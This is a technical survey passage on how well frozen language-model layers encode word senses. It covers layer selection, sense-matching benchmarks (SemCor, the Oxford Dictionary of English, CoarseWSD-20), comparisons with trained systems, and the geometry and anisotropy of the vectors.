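On validation data, a profile does little better than the best single layer. Its advantage appears on the standard test collection, where some single layers did far worse than expected but the profiles for the same models did not. XLNet-large's layer 8 fell from 72.7 on validation data to 57.5 on the test, below the most-frequent-sense baseline, while the profile scored 73.8. RoBERTa-large's layer 15 fell from 74.9 to 66.3, while its profile scored 74.7. The test included senses whose vectors were copied from related WordNet entries, which the validation set excluded. This difference can't fully explain the drops, because the profiles also use copied vectors and take much of their weight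 from the same part of the network. In 11 of the 14 models, the recommended profile beat every conventional choice of layers on the restricted test.

### Labels used to choose the layers

Choosing layers this way is mildly supervised, because the weights depend on 14,645 words with human sense labels, in addition to the SemCor labels used to build the sense vectors. It relies less on supervision than the method introduced with ELMo, in which an optimiser learns a separate weight for each layer from the task itself. A sense profile has little room to fit noise, because its only adjustable number is the temperature and the same value is recommended for every model.

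How much the extra labels help depends on the model. In the finished system, replacing the sum of the last four layers with a profile did not change BERT-large's score of 75.2 F1 in restricted matching. It raised RoBERTa-large's score by 0.4 points, ALBERT-xxlarge's by 1.7, and XLNet-large's from 56.4 to 74.1. A researcher who tried XLNet-large with the sum of the last four layers and no labelled validation data would have wrongly concluded that its vectors contained little information about senses.

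### Word identity and the two kinds of matching

Unrestricted matching compares a token vector with every sense in the inventory, without using the lemma or part of speech. Loureiro and colleagues call this task Uninformed Sense Matching. The vector has to identify the word as well as its sense, whereas in restricted matching the dictionary lookup supplies the word. If the vector loses the difference between "race" and "run", which share the sense "compete", the rule can't distinguish that sense of "race" from the same sense of "run".

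In all 14 models, the best layer for unrestricted matching was lower than for restricted matching. The gap was twelve layers in BERT-large and only one in XLNet-large. Loureiro and colleagues attribute this to information about word identity in the lower layers. But word identity isn't enough by itself, since the starting vectors did poorly in both tasks. Unrestricted matching benefits from a mixture of layers, which fits the higher temperature recommended for it.

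With BERT-large, using the unrestricted profile for restricted matching lowered F1 from 75.2 to 72.9. Using the restricted profile for unrestricted matching hurt performance much more. The share of cases in which the right sense was among the five nearest fell from 86.7% to 73.6%.

More recent experiments support the link between lower layers and word identity, with some complications. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, compared activations inside the layers of nine models for 407 ambiguous words from SemCor. They measured the similarity of four kinds of sentence pair and combined the averages into one ratio:

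*R* = (same word, different sense − different word, same sense) / (same word, same sense − different word, different sense)

The ratio is positive when sharing a word form makes activations more similar than sharing a meaning does. It fell from 0.74 to 0.29 across GPT-2's layers, and more steeply in BERT and ELECTRA, which both read context on both sides. It stayed above zero in every layer tested, so by this measure even the upper layers respond more to a word's form than to its meaning. However, the measure applies to individual units inside a layer, not to the token vectors used for matching.

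Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, found a less steady decline. They trained a linear probe on each layer of several recent models, including Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, to recover the input token. Recovery was easiest in the earliest layers and hardest around the middle. It became somewhat easier in later layers, then harder again near the output.

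Rizwan and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict the 1,000 most frequent senses in SemCor from Gemma 3's vectors. Scores dipped in the middle layers and then partly recovered, but the later layers were no better than the early ones. They suggest that later layers represent the whole sequence and keep less detail about single tokens. The test's design may also have helped the early layers, because a probe that chooses among 1,000 senses of many different words can exclude most of them by recognising the word. This makes the task more like unrestricted matching than like choosing between the senses of a known lemma.

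The balance between word form and context may depend on how a model was trained. In *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026) also assume that the word form supplies the candidate senses and the context selects one. They tested whether probes could recognise relations between words, such as synonymy or one thing being a kind of another. Word form tended to matter more in their autoregressive model, and context mattered more in the masked model and in a diffusion model, which generates text by refining it repeatedly. Because they tested relations between words, their results only suggest that autoregressive and masked models might need different sense profiles.

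### How well unrestricted matching works

For the final test, Loureiro and colleagues added definitions, vectors copied to senses without examples, and the automatic labels for words with only one sense. They asked for two kinds of answer: a lemma-specific sense, such as "race" meaning to compete, and a concept, which is the whole synset that "race" shares with "run".

| Sense vectors | Lemma-specific senses, F1 | Right sense among the five nearest, % | Concepts, F1 |
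|---|---|---|---|
| LMMS (2019), without definitions | 52.2 | 66.9 | 29.4 |
| LMMS (2019), with definitions joined on | 34.8 | 60.3 | 32.5 |
| ARES, BERT-large | 61.4 | 84.7 | 60.7 |
| LMMS-SP, BERT-large | 60.8 | 86.7 | 51.0 |
| LMMS-SP, XLNet-large | 60.1 | 87.3 | 51.7 |
| LMMS-SP, RoBERTa-large | 62.2 | 86.9 | 50.2 |
| LMMS-SP, ALBERT-xxlarge | 62.9 | 87.6 | 52.7 |

With ALBERT-xxlarge, the nearest sense vector in the whole inventory was the right one 62.9% of the time. The same model scored 75.5 when the search was limited to senses matching the word's lemma and part of speech, so removing that limit lowered the score by less than 13 points. The token vector evidently already contains most of the information that the dictionary lookup provides. That isn't surprising, since the model received the word itself as input, but the older choice of layers made much of this information hard to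 recover.

The rise from 52.2 to 62.9 combines several changes, including a different model. A comparison using BERT-large, SemCor labels and no definitions isolates the effect of the layers. The sum of the last four layers scored 52.5, and the sense profile scored 60.0. In the same test, XLNet-large scored 27.9 with its final layer alone, 59.0 with layer 7 and 60.4 with its sense profile.

The automatic labels mainly help put the right sense among the nearest few when it isn't the nearest. In the finished BERT-large system, the right sense was among the five nearest in 86.7% of cases. This fell to 76.3% without the labels, and to 74.6% when the system went back to using the last four layers. The labels and the change of layers therefore matter about equally on this measure.

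LMMS-SP scored about 10 points lower on concepts than on lemma-specific senses, although WordNet has far fewer concepts to choose from. A likely reason is that a vector averaged from examples of "race" keeps traces of the word itself, which help match it to new occurrences of "race". A concept vector mixes traces of several words, so it gets less of this help. If so, part of the 62.9 on lemma-specific senses reflects recognition of the word rather than its meaning.

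ARES, a set of sense vectors built from a much larger body of automatically labelled sentences, scored almost the same on both, so the drop isn't inevitable. Loureiro and colleagues credit ARES's additional contexts, which its makers collected for whole concepts. ARES did this well despite the disadvantage of using averages of its lemma-specific vectors as concept vectors. LMMS-SP did better with concept vectors computed directly from the labelled examples than with such averages.

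#### Similarity between senses

If matching across the whole inventory works, the distances between stored sense vectors should also reflect how similar the senses are. Loureiro and colleagues compared these distances with human similarity ratings for 377 pairs of noun concepts. People rated hayfield and grassland as very similar, for example, and decoration and envelope as less similar. The correlation was 0.795 for XLNet-large with the unrestricted profile and 0.411 with its last four layers. The 2019 LMMS vectors reached 0.712.

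XLNet-large thus gave the best sense similarities of the four models, although it was the weakest at restricted matching. It also came first at judging how similar two words are in a given passage. A ranking of models by disambiguation score is therefore a poor guide to which model arranges meanings most sensibly overall. The profiles did not always improve results. The recommended profile was the best choice in 17 of the 20 combinations of five tasks and four models, and the three exceptions were all in tasks other than the two used to derive the profiles.

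### Layer choice in newer models

Work from 2025 and 2026 agrees with the 2021 study that the final layer is a poor default and that the best depth has to be measured for each model. In *How Much Do Encoder Models Know About Word Senses?*, Teglia, Tedeschi and Navigli (2025) found that the best layer was near the top in BERT and RoBERTa but in the middle in DeBERTa-v3, which was trained to detect replaced words. For autoregressive models, *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) cites a finding that information about word meaning peaks around layers 6 to 8 of 32 in Llama 2. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* cites a finding that the best depth for separating homonyms in these models differs between model families.

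The training objective could explain XLNet's unusual behaviour in the 2021 scores, but it can't account for all of these differences. The two XLNet models had the same objective and training corpus, yet one peaked near the top and the other in the lower half. Loureiro and colleagues called for controlled experiments that vary one factor at a time, but noted that training models of this size for the purpose might cost too much.

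Researchers have also looked for better ways to choose and combine layers for tasks other than identifying word senses. *Improving LLM Final Representations with Inter-Layer Geometry* (2026) points out that a weighted sum, which ELMo introduced and sense profiles also use, cannot capture non-linear interactions between layers. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (2026) describes a selection method that beat both the last layer and learned layer weights on a range of text and image tasks. Neither result concerns disambiguation, so it is still unknown whether a more elaborate combination would recover senses that a sense profile misses.

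## How accurately do frozen masked models tell senses apart?

For words with several well-documented senses, frozen models pick the right WordNet sense about 70% of the time and the right Oxford Dictionary of English (ODE) sense about 90% of the time. Teglia and colleagues obtained both figures by scoring every layer of five 12-layer models: two versions of BERT (with and without capital letters), RoBERTa, ELECTRA and DeBERTa-v3. All five read context on both sides, but only BERT and RoBERTa are strictly masked models, because ELECTRA and DeBERTa-v3 learned to detect words that another network had replaced.

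Teglia and colleagues computed one average vector per sense and matched each test token to the nearest average, with the lemma and part of speech known. The WordNet labels came from SemCor, and the ODE data consisted of about 785,000 example sentences for 79,004 senses. They removed words with only one sense and all senses with fewer than five examples, then built the averages from 80% of the remaining data and tested on the other 20%.

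The table gives F1 scores, with the number of the best layer in brackets.

| Model | ODE, layer 1 | ODE, best layer | ODE, layer 12 | SemCor, layer 1 | SemCor, best layer | SemCor, layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, lower case only | 71.3 | 88.7 (11) | 88.6 | 46.7 | 69.2 (10) | 67.9 |
| BERT, with capitals | 65.5 | 88.1 (11) | 87.5 | 41.8 | 69.7 (10) | 68.1 |
| RoBERTa | 69.9 | 87.7 (11) | 86.5 | 49.1 | 69.7 (10) | 65.6 |
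| ELECTRA | 69.3 | 86.6 (5) | 82.2 | 48.2 | 70.2 (9) | 67.0 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 72.8 | 90.5 (7) | 75.9 | 49.0 | 71.1 (7 and 8) | 55.2 |

DeBERTa-v3 had the highest score on both datasets. But on SemCor, the best layers of all five models were within two points of each other, so the choice of layer mattered much more than the choice of model. DeBERTa-v3's final layer scored 14.5 points below its best layer on the ODE and 15.9 points below it on SemCor. On both datasets, it scored lower than the final layer of any other model.

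Teglia and colleagues expected ELECTRA to do poorly because one of its training objectives pulls the vectors of similar words together while the other pushes them apart. ELECTRA came last on ODE, which fits that expectation, but second on SemCor, which fits it less well.

### Why the Oxford scores are higher

The same model, using the same matching rule, scored 19 points higher on one dictionary than on the other. Teglia and colleagues considered three explanations.

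They first considered granularity, because critics have long complained that WordNet divides meanings too finely. They ruled this explanation out because the words they tested averaged 2.93 senses in the ODE and 2.82 in SemCor. But these averages don't measure how close the senses are in meaning, which is what the complaint is about. The averages also count each word once, whereas SemCor is running text, which repeats common words, and common words tend to have more senses. A typical SemCor test item may therefore have had more candidate senses than the average suggests.

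Another possible explanation for the gap is sense frequency. SemCor has many examples of a few common senses and few of the rest, whereas the ODE has similar numbers for common and rare senses. When Teglia and colleagues limited both datasets to five examples per sense, DeBERTa-v3's best score fell from 71.1 to 70.9 on SemCor and from 90.5 to 88.1 on the ODE. The gap shrank only from 19.4 to 17.2 points, so unequal numbers of examples explain little of it.

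That left the example sentences themselves. If the sentences for one sense resemble each other and differ from those for the word's other senses, matching should be easy. Suppose a sense *s* has *n* labelled occurrences with token vectors **e**₁ to **e**ₙ, and the word's other senses together have *m* occurrences with token vectors **f**₁ to **f**ₘ. Internal similarity is the average cosine between two different occurrences of the same sense:

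internal(*s*) = 1/(*n*(*n* − 1)) Σᵢ Σⱼ cos(**e**ᵢ, **e**ⱼ), for *j* ≠ *i*

External similarity is the average cosine between an occurrence of *s* and an occurrence of another sense of the same word:

external(*s*) = 1/(*nm*) Σᵢ Σⱼ cos(**e**ᵢ, **f**ⱼ)

These are the averages for DeBERTa-v3, multiplied by 100, next to its F1 scores:

| Dataset | Layer | Internal similarity | External similarity | Difference | F1 |
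|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODE | 1 | 83.4 | 26.1 | 57.3 | 72.8 |
| ODE | 7 | 69.2 | 17.8 | 51.4 | 90.5 |
| ODE | 12 | 82.5 | 26.3 | 56.2 | 75.9 |
| SemCor | 1 | 83.4 | 80.3 | 3.2 | 49.0 |
| SemCor | 7 | 60.9 | 48.1 | 12.8 | 71.1 |
| SemCor | 12 | 81.9 | 78.7 | 3.2 | 55.2 |

At layer 7, occurrences of different senses are far apart in the ODE and fairly close together in SemCor. Teglia and colleagues concluded that most of the gap arises because the ODE's examples distinguish the senses more clearly. They added that dictionary examples may be less varied and less realistic than SemCor's sentences, which come from texts written in the 1960s.

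### A difference that is already there at layer 1

The similarities at layer 1 make this explanation hard to accept as it stands. The model has mixed in context only once by then, so a token vector still mostly reflects the word itself. Two occurrences of the same word should therefore be very similar whatever their senses. Their similarity is 80.3 in SemCor but only 26.1 in the ODE, although internal similarity at layer 1 is the same in both datasets. It is hard to see how a single layer could separate senses so widely in the ODE and barely in SemCor.

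The ODE figures also fit poorly with the F1 scores. If the typical cosine were 0.83 between two occurrences of the same sense and 0.26 between two occurrences of different senses, nearly every new occurrence would be closest to the average for its own sense. Matching at layer 1 would be almost perfect, but it scored only 72.8. The difference between internal and external similarity is also larger at layers 1 and 12 than at layer 7, which had the best F1, but in SemCor the difference is largest at layer 7, as one would expect.

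One possible explanation is that many of the ODE comparisons were between different forms of a word, such as singular and plural, or even between different words, which would lower external similarity even if context had no effect. The published averages are only weak evidence that the ODE's senses are easier to tell apart by meaning.

The F1 scores also suggest that much of the ODE's advantage doesn't depend on deep processing of the sentence. DeBERTa-v3 scored 23.7 points higher on the ODE than on SemCor at layer 1, compared with 19.4 points at layer 7. With five examples per sense, the lead was 15.5 points at layer 1 and 17.2 at the best layer. Surface features of the examples could produce such a lead, for instance if one sense usually appears in the plural or next to the same word. Context still helped a great deal on both datasets, with DeBERTa-v3's errors falling by about 65% on the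 ODE and 43% on SemCor between layer 1 and layer 7.

The main results don't include a baseline that always picks a word's most common sense. This baseline would score fairly high on SemCor, where one sense often dominates, so the gain from reading the vectors could be much smaller than a reader would expect from the score of 71.1. It would score much lower on the ODE, where the examples are spread more evenly across senses. The gain over the baseline therefore probably differs between the two datasets even more than the raw scores do.

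The test also requires at least five examples of each sense. The median sense in SemCor has two, so this rule excludes more than half of the labelled senses there, and the results apply only to senses with more examples. Raising the minimum to ten made little difference, with DeBERTa-v3's best scores becoming 91.4 on the ODE and 71.5 on SemCor.

### The effect of the labelled sentences

Results also differed greatly between datasets in earlier tests. Wiedemann and colleagues compared BERT-large with ELMo and Flair, a system that joins a fixed word vector to the outputs of two character-by-character language models. They gave each test item the sense of its closest labelled example.

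Two of their four test sets, from the Senseval-2 and Senseval-3 competitions, focus on a few dozen or a few hundred words and come with training sentences for them. The other two, from SemEval-2007, have no training sentences, so the table's results for them use labels from SemCor.

| Test set | Labelled examples per sense | Most-frequent-sense baseline | Flair | ELMo | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
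| Senseval-2 | 11.2 | 54.8 | 65.3 | 67.6 | 76.1 |
| Senseval-3 | 32.6 | 59.0 | 68.8 | 70.7 | 78.6 |
| SemEval-2007, similar senses merged | 6.8 | 70.9 | 69.2 | 70.8 | 73.6 |
| SemEval-2007, full WordNet senses | 6.8 | 48.4 | 45.9 | 52.6 | 59.8 |

BERT beat the baseline by about 20 points on both Senseval sets and set new records on them, ahead of a network trained for the task. On the SemEval sets, BERT led the baseline by 2.7 and 11.4 points, while Flair fell below it on both. Part of the shortfall on SemEval came from matches with the wrong part of speech. When Wiedemann and colleagues excluded those matches, BERT's scores with SemCor rose from 73.6 to 79.3 on one set and from 59.8 to 61.4 on the other.

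Replacing SemCor with labelled words from WordNet's own definitions raised BERT's score on the merged senses from 73.6 to 81.1 but lowered it on the full WordNet senses from 59.8 to 55.2. Wiedemann and colleagues argued that matching works best when the labelled sentences resemble the test sentences in both structure and content.

The method can also choose the wrong sense when two sentences have a similar subject. In their example from a war story, a marine tells an officer to get down behind a "grass bank" and throws a grenade into the river. The closest labelled sentence described guns along a "river bank", so the method chose the wrong one of two similar senses, a long ridge and sloping land. The military setting apparently affected the match more than the phrase "grass bank", which appeared in other labelled sentences.

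Another recorded error looks more like a labeling mistake. Two sentences about property companies both use "land bank" to mean a stock of building land, but one has the label for a supply or stock and the other has the label for a financial institution. BERT's vectors matched the two uses, and the scoring counted the match as an error.

### Twenty nouns with clearly different senses

*Analysis and Evaluation of Language Models for Word Sense Disambiguation* (Loureiro, Pilehvar and colleagues, 2021) introduces CoarseWSD-20, a test of what frozen vectors can do in easier conditions. It covers 20 nouns with two to five senses each, such as "crane" (the machine or the bird) and "java" (the island or the programming language). Each sense corresponds to a Wikipedia page, and the labels come from links to that page in other articles. Two experts chose the words and discarded senses that people would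 struggle to distinguish, so high scores were likely. Human annotators chose the right sense at least 96% of the time for every word except "bass" (90%) and "club" (86%).

Loureiro and colleagues compared fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's weights using the labelled sentences, with matching against averages. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the model for each noun. They also trained a linear classifier on fixed word vectors for comparison.

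| Method | Micro F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent sense | 66.5 | 33.2 |
| Classifier trained on fixed word vectors | 93.8 | 84.9 |
| BERT-base, frozen, averages | 94.0 | 94.5 |
| BERT-large, frozen, averages | 95.8 | 96.4 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge, frozen, averages | 96.4 | 96.1 |
| BERT-base, fine-tuned | 97.4 | 95.2 |
| BERT-large, fine-tuned | 97.5 | 95.1 |

Micro F1 gives every occurrence the same weight, so common senses dominate it. Macro F1 gives every sense of a word the same weight.

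The fixed vectors reach 93.8 in micro F1, which suggests that the other words in the sentence are usually enough to identify these senses, even without a model of how those words fit together. BERT-large's token vectors add only two points in micro F1 but 11.5 in macro F1, so their main advantage here is with less common senses.

Fine-tuning raised micro F1 for both BERT models. It also raised BERT-base's macro F1 slightly, from 94.5 to 95.2, but lowered BERT-large's from 96.4 to 95.1. Loureiro and colleagues explain that a fine-tuned model learns how common each sense is in the training sentences, while averages don't reflect this. For "deck", which refers to part of a ship far more often than to part of a building, BERT-large's macro F1 was 95.7 with averages and 78.0 after fine-tuning.

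Averages can also lose useful information. For "bass", using them gave a micro F1 of 84.5, compared with 95.8 after fine-tuning and 94.2 for the classifier on fixed vectors. "Bass" means the bass guitar in 72% of its test sentences, so knowing how common each sense is probably helped the trained systems.

#### How many examples an average needs

Averaging token vectors requires very few labelled sentences. Loureiro and colleagues reduced the training data while keeping the original sense proportions, then measured macro F1 across all senses and F1 for each word's least common sense. All figures are for BERT-large.

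| Training data used | All senses, averages | All senses, fine-tuned | Least common sense, averages | Least common sense, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.4 | 74.2 | 91.6 | 52.1 |
| 10% | 95.6 | 85.8 | 94.1 | 71.9 |
| 100% | 96.4 | 95.1 | 96.6 | 91.0 |

With 1% of the data, averages lost two points in macro F1 and fine-tuning lost 21. A separate experiment used the same number of examples for every sense, from one to 30. Averages gave competitive results with three examples per sense, and more examples improved them only slightly.

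Results were less reliable with a single example. In three runs with different examples, matching mistook the machine sense of "crane" for the bird in 15%, 0% and 27% of cases. Fine-tuning was less stable, making the same mistake in 12%, 25% and 72% of cases. With so little training data, a misleading nearby word could also determine the result. For example, a sentence about a Roman "square" with two temples tended to be classified as about a square number, apparently because it contained "two".

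Few examples were also enough in the SemCor tests by Teglia and colleagues, where five per sense did as well as all of them. A shortage of examples therefore can't be the main reason DeBERTa-v3 missed 29% of the SemCor items, since every sense in that test had at least five.

The averages also worked on text from other sources. Loureiro and colleagues collected 221 sentences for seven of the nouns from SemCor and the standard test collection, and matched them against averages built from Wikipedia. BERT-large scored 93.8 micro F1 and 94.7 macro F1. Several of the words had fewer than 30 sentences, so the scores for individual words are unreliable.

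Results are similar for homonyms. Teglia and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Proietti and others in which pretrained models distinguished homonymous senses with up to 95% accuracy without fine-tuning. They call this a simplified version of disambiguation because it leaves out the related senses that make WordNet difficult.

Merging similar WordNet senses raises scores, but not to the level seen on CoarseWSD-20. When Loureiro and colleagues merged senses in the same subject area on the standard collection, BERT-large's score rose from 73.5 to 82.8. The most-frequent-sense baseline rose even more, from 64.8 to 76.2, so the model's lead shrank from 8.7 to 6.6 points. The high CoarseWSD-20 scores therefore also depend on the choice of words and the supply of examples for each sense.

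### The gap to trained systems

The standard collection allows a comparison with systems that learned to disambiguate. Loureiro and colleagues compiled scores dating from 2018 to 2020, some from their own runs and others from the original papers. The scores show how far the simplest read-outs were from the best systems of the time.

| System | What it learns from sense labels | F1 |
|---|---|---|
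| Most-frequent-sense baseline | Counts of senses | 64.8 |
| ELMo | Averages only | 69.0 |
| BERT-large | Averages only | 73.5 |
| LMMS | Averages, extended with WordNet's links and definitions | 75.4 |
| GlossBERT | New weights for BERT itself | 77.0 |
| Sense compression | New layers on top of BERT's vectors | 79.0 |
| BEM | New weights for BERT itself | 79.0 |
| EWISER | A classifier that uses stored sense vectors and WordNet's links | 80.1 |

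Averaging BERT-large's vectors closes 8.7 of the 15.3 points between the baseline and EWISER, and LMMS closes 10.6. The sense profiles described above made little difference, scoring 75.5 at best. The true gap between these methods and GlossBERT, BEM and EWISER may be slightly smaller, because those three systems' settings were chosen using part of the collection.

Recovering the missing points may not require changes to the model. Sense compression, a system by Vial and others, takes BERT's vectors as input and trains extra layers on top of them. It scored the same as BEM, which retrains BERT. This suggests that the vectors contain more information about senses than comparing cosines can extract. The evidence is indirect, though, because the extra layers can combine information from the whole sentence in new ways. The system also averages over several trained networks and uses WordNet to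 reduce the number of senses it chooses from.

After finding that the middle layers of frozen DeBERTa-v3 gave the best matches, Teglia and colleagues removed everything above layer 7 and trained the rest by GlossBERT's method. The shortened model scored 79.5 on the standard collection, the same as the full model, and took about 22 hours to train instead of 38. The top five layers evidently contributed nothing to disambiguation, even when they were trained for it.

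Scores also vary by part of speech. With BERT-large's averages, verbs scored lowest, at 63.2, compared with 75.1 for nouns and 85.3 for adverbs. But verbs also gained the most over the most-frequent-sense baseline, at 13.6 points, compared with 7.5 for nouns and 4.8 for adverbs. Adverbs score high mostly because one sense is usually right.

Trained systems have improved since 2020. Navigli puts the best systems built on models like BERT at about 83. He also reports that a medium-sized open language model scored 86.5 on English after being fine-tuned on multilingual data in *Exploring the Word Sense Disambiguation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Basile, Siciliani and colleagues, 2025). The test sets differ, so the gap between these scores and LMMS's 75.4 is approximate.

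Large models can also do well without such training. According to Navigli, *Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?* (2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o chose between WordNet definitions about as accurately as ConSeC, one of the best systems trained for the task, and that a human annotator scored 91.3. The best prompted models of 2026 reach the 95% mentioned earlier, on a corrected version of the standard collection.

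## Are senses encoded linearly, as clusters or as a continuum?

Trained layers recover more sense information from BERT's vectors than cosine matching does, so it matters how the vectors encode that information. A flat boundary separates BERT's vectors for some pairs of common senses fairly well, but the vectors on either side often don't form isolated clusters. A modest number of directions may hold much of the sense information, though the evidence is weaker than it first looks.

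These are three different claims, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The senses of a word form separate clusters | Group the word's token vectors without labels, then compare the groups with the dictionary senses |
| A plane separates the senses | Train a linear classifier on some occurrences and score it on others |
| A low-dimensional subspace holds the sense information | Project the vectors onto a few directions, repeat the matching, and compare with random directions |

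A plane can separate two senses even if they don't form clusters. If the vectors for a word's occurrences were spread evenly along a line from one meaning to the other, a plane through the middle could classify them all correctly, even with no gap at the boundary.

Nearest-neighbour matching against averages already tests for a plane. If **a** and **b** are the sense vectors of two candidates, both scaled to length 1, the rule chooses the first sense when

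**t** · (**a** − **b**) > 0

and the points where this product is exactly 0 form a plane through the origin. In the invented "bank" example, **a** − **b** is about (0.55, −0.63, 0.01), and its product with **t** is about 0.02, so the rule chooses the financial sense. The third number, which all occurrences of "bank" shared, almost cancels out. The matching scores reported above are therefore evidence of linear separation, but they don't show whether there are gaps between senses.

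### Looking for clusters

Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, built a tool that retrieves 1,000 Wikipedia sentences containing a given word, computes the word's token vectors with the 12-layer BERT, and plots them in two dimensions. The plot for "die" has three well-separated groups, each for a different meaning. Within one of them, the sentences are arranged roughly by how many people died.

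Such plots are only suggestive because the tool uses UMAP, a non-linear method designed to keep near neighbours together, and the gaps it draws between groups can be misleading. PCA is a linear alternative that keeps the directions along which the data vary most. *How does BERT capture semantics?* (Yenicelik, Schmidt and Kilcher, 2020) presents a PCA plot of "run" as one of many counterexamples to a clean division between meanings.

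Yenicelik and colleagues also ran a quantitative test on up to 500 occurrences per word from SemCor and a news corpus. They reduced BERT's final-layer vectors to 20 dimensions with PCA and applied five clustering algorithms that determine the number of groups automatically. With default settings, none found distinct clusters. They then searched for better settings and compared the groups with WordNet labels using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for random ones. The best score was 0.457, from a method that links occurrences with high cosine similarity and passes group labels along the links. The other four scored between 0.170 and 0.316. Yenicelik and colleagues required at least 0.7 to claim a significant overlap, and concluded that the senses form regions that pass seamlessly into one another.

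The best score is optimistic because it is the maximum found during the search, but the test also put BERT at a disadvantage. It used the final layer, which is rarely the best one for senses, and an index that penalises groups finer than WordNet's senses. For "arms", the best method produced one group for weapons and three that Yenicelik and colleagues describe as a person's arms in frightened, loving and confident contexts. They take this as a sign that sentiment affects the grouping. But their sample sentence for the confident group is about the robotic arms of a space shuttle, so that group may differ in topic or meaning as well.

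Some words divide more easily than others. "Rock" has a stone sense and a music sense, but "book" can mean the object or its contents, often both at once. Garí Soler and Apidianaki (2021), in *Let's Play Mono-Poly*, measured this for 56 words with ten sentences each. They clustered each word's BERT vectors and computed the silhouette coefficient, which for a single occurrence is

(*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

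where *a* is its average distance to the rest of its own group and *b* its average distance to the nearest other group. The average over all occurrences is high when the groups are compact and far apart. Words with higher averages were also the words on which human raters agreed more about how similar the uses were, with a rank correlation of 0.69. Clustering the raters' own similarity scores gave 0.80. The 0.69 comes from the best of BERT's 12 layers on these same words, so it may be slightly too high. Even so, the result suggests that "clusters or a continuum" has no single answer for the whole vocabulary.

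A vector can also move partway from one sense towards another. Coenen and colleagues took 25,096 pairs of SemCor sentences that use the same word in different senses, such as "went to London" and "went prone on his stomach", and joined each pair with "and". They measured each token vector's cosine similarity to the average vector for its own sense, and divided it by the similarity to the average for the other sense. In the final layer, this ratio fell from 1.43 for separate sentences to 1.28 for joined ones, and the share of vectors closer to the wrong average rose from 2.43% to 8.23%. Joining a random sentence instead did not change the ratio. Most vectors therefore shifted without crossing the boundary between senses, which would be expected if attention mixes in cues from a neighbouring clause whether or not they apply to the word. The error rates are probably too low for new text, because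 each average included the occurrence being tested.

### Words with one sense and words with several

If vectors reflected only the sense in use, ten occurrences of "room" in its chamber sense should resemble each other about as much as ten occurrences of "hotel", which has only one sense in WordNet. Garí Soler and Apidianaki tested this with 418 words of each kind. They computed self-similarity, the average cosine over all pairs of a word's occurrences, for ten sentences at a time. The labels served only to choose the sentences. BERT gave the same order in every layer, and context2vec gave it too, with smaller differences:

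| Ten sentences containing | Self-similarity, context2vec |
|---|---|
| A word with one sense | 0.40 |
| A word with several senses, all in the same sense | 0.38 |
| A word with several senses, chosen at random | 0.37 |
| A word with several senses, spread across its senses | 0.35 |

The differences between the last three rows reflect the senses in the sentences, but the difference between the first two can't, because all ten sentences in each of those rows use one sense. Garí Soler and Apidianaki conclude that BERT acquired information about a word's range of meanings during pretraining, perhaps because ambiguous words occur in more varied contexts.

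Word frequency is a rival explanation, since common words tend to have more senses. A classifier that used the cosines between a word's BERT vectors in different contexts distinguished one-sense words from the rest with 79% accuracy, but one that used only word frequency reached 77%, a difference of two or three words out of the 126 tested. BERT's lead over frequency was larger when the classifiers sorted words into four bands by number of senses, at 49% compared with 41%, where guessing would get 25%. The order of the bands also stayed the same when the researchers matched them for frequency, so frequency doesn't account for all of the effect.

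How much a word's vectors vary between occurrences is a poor measure of its ambiguity. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, found that the vectors for words such as "the", "of" and "to" are among the least similar from one occurrence to the next, though these words have few senses and merely occur in all kinds of sentences. He concluded that BERT, ELMo and GPT-2 don't simply assign each word one of a finite number of sense vectors.

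His finding that a single fixed vector accounts for less than 5% of the variance supports the same conclusion, but the figure needs careful interpretation. It is the share of variance along the first principal component of a word's vectors, minus the same share for randomly chosen words. If all words have a strong direction in common, the subtraction also removes much of what a word's own occurrences share. The result counts against a model in which a word's vector switches between a few fixed points. It is compatible with vectors that scatter widely around a few centres, and matching against averages requires only that.

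### What distorts cosine similarity

Most of these cluster tests depend on cosine similarity, which can be misleading when vectors crowd into a narrow cone, a property called anisotropy. Researchers measure anisotropy by the average cosine between randomly chosen words. In GPT-2, Ethayarajh found an average of about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and nearly 1 in the last layer. If a word's self-similarity, the average cosine between its vectors in different contexts, is 0.95, then context hardly affects the word if random words average 0, but affects it a great deal if they average 0.99. Ethayarajh therefore subtracts each layer's average for random words. This makes layers easier to compare, but it can't change which sense vector is closest, because it lowers every cosine in a layer by the same amount.

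Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced the crowding to a handful of dimensions. The cosine is a sum with one term per dimension,

cos(**u**, **v**) = Σᵢ *u*ᵢ*v*ᵢ / (‖**u**‖ ‖**v**‖)

so it is possible to calculate how much each dimension contributes. The vectors (1, 0, 10) and (0, 1, 10), for instance, have a cosine of 0.99, all of it from the third number. Without that number, the cosine is 0.

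If the third number were 10 in every vector, it would raise all the cosines but leave their order much the same. The order can change more when the dominant number also varies. To measure this, Timkey and van Schijndel took 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia and removed the dimension that contributed most to the cosine. They then calculated how much of the original variation in cosine the remaining dimensions could explain.

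| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from the largest dimension | Variation explained without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 82% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 57% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 12% |
| word2vec | 0.130 | 3% | 99.8% |

In BERT's layer 11, one dimension out of 768 thus largely determines which random tokens count as similar. GPT-2 looks better in this table, where only one dimension is removed, but removing three lowers its last figure from 82% to 23%. The dominant dimensions correlate strongly with a token's position and with punctuation. Timkey and van Schijndel set one dimension at a time to zero and found that the dominant dimensions are not the ones that matter most to the model's predictions.

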